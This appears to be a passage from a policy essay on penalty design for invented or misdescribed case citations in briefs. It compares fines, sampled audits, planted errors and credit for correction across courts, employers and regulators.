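Suppose the fines for a brief's invented cases come to $20,000. A court could reduce them to $10,000 with a cap or by halving every fine, but only halving would still add $500 for each misdescribed case. A court that wants to be merciful should therefore reduce the fines by a percentage. If it needs a firm limit because some people could never pay more, it can set separate limits for invented and misdescribed cases, so that a long list of invented cases doesn't use up the whole amount.

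### Matching the design to the setting

The choice of penalty depends largely on what the authority can see and control. A court sees only finished briefs, and many of the people who file them have little money. An employer controls the AI drafts and can reward good work as well as punish bad. A regulator can demand records and decide who audits a company, but it seldom sees the checking itself.

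| Design | Court | Employer | Regulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine scaled to detection | Modest increases only, since paraphrases are arguable and many people can't pay | Poor fit, since staff may refuse the work | Suits large companies when the harm is measurable |
| Close reading of a random sample | Good fit if clerks have the time | Good fit, with a second reviewer repeating some of the work | Good fit, with auditors whom the regulator assigns and a central fund pays |
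| Planted errors | Only for checks by the court's own staff | Best fit, if the errors are realistic and include subtle ones | Useful for testing human oversight, with the company's help |
| Penalty for a missing check | Supporting sentences for the most important cases | Useful if somebody verifies a sample of the records | Suits duties to review AI output, with the same condition |
| Fixed fines, discretion and credit for correction | Best starting point, combined with close reading of a sample | Fixed consequences for skipped lookups, and none for errors that staff report early | Fixed penalties for missing notices and variable ones for poor oversight |
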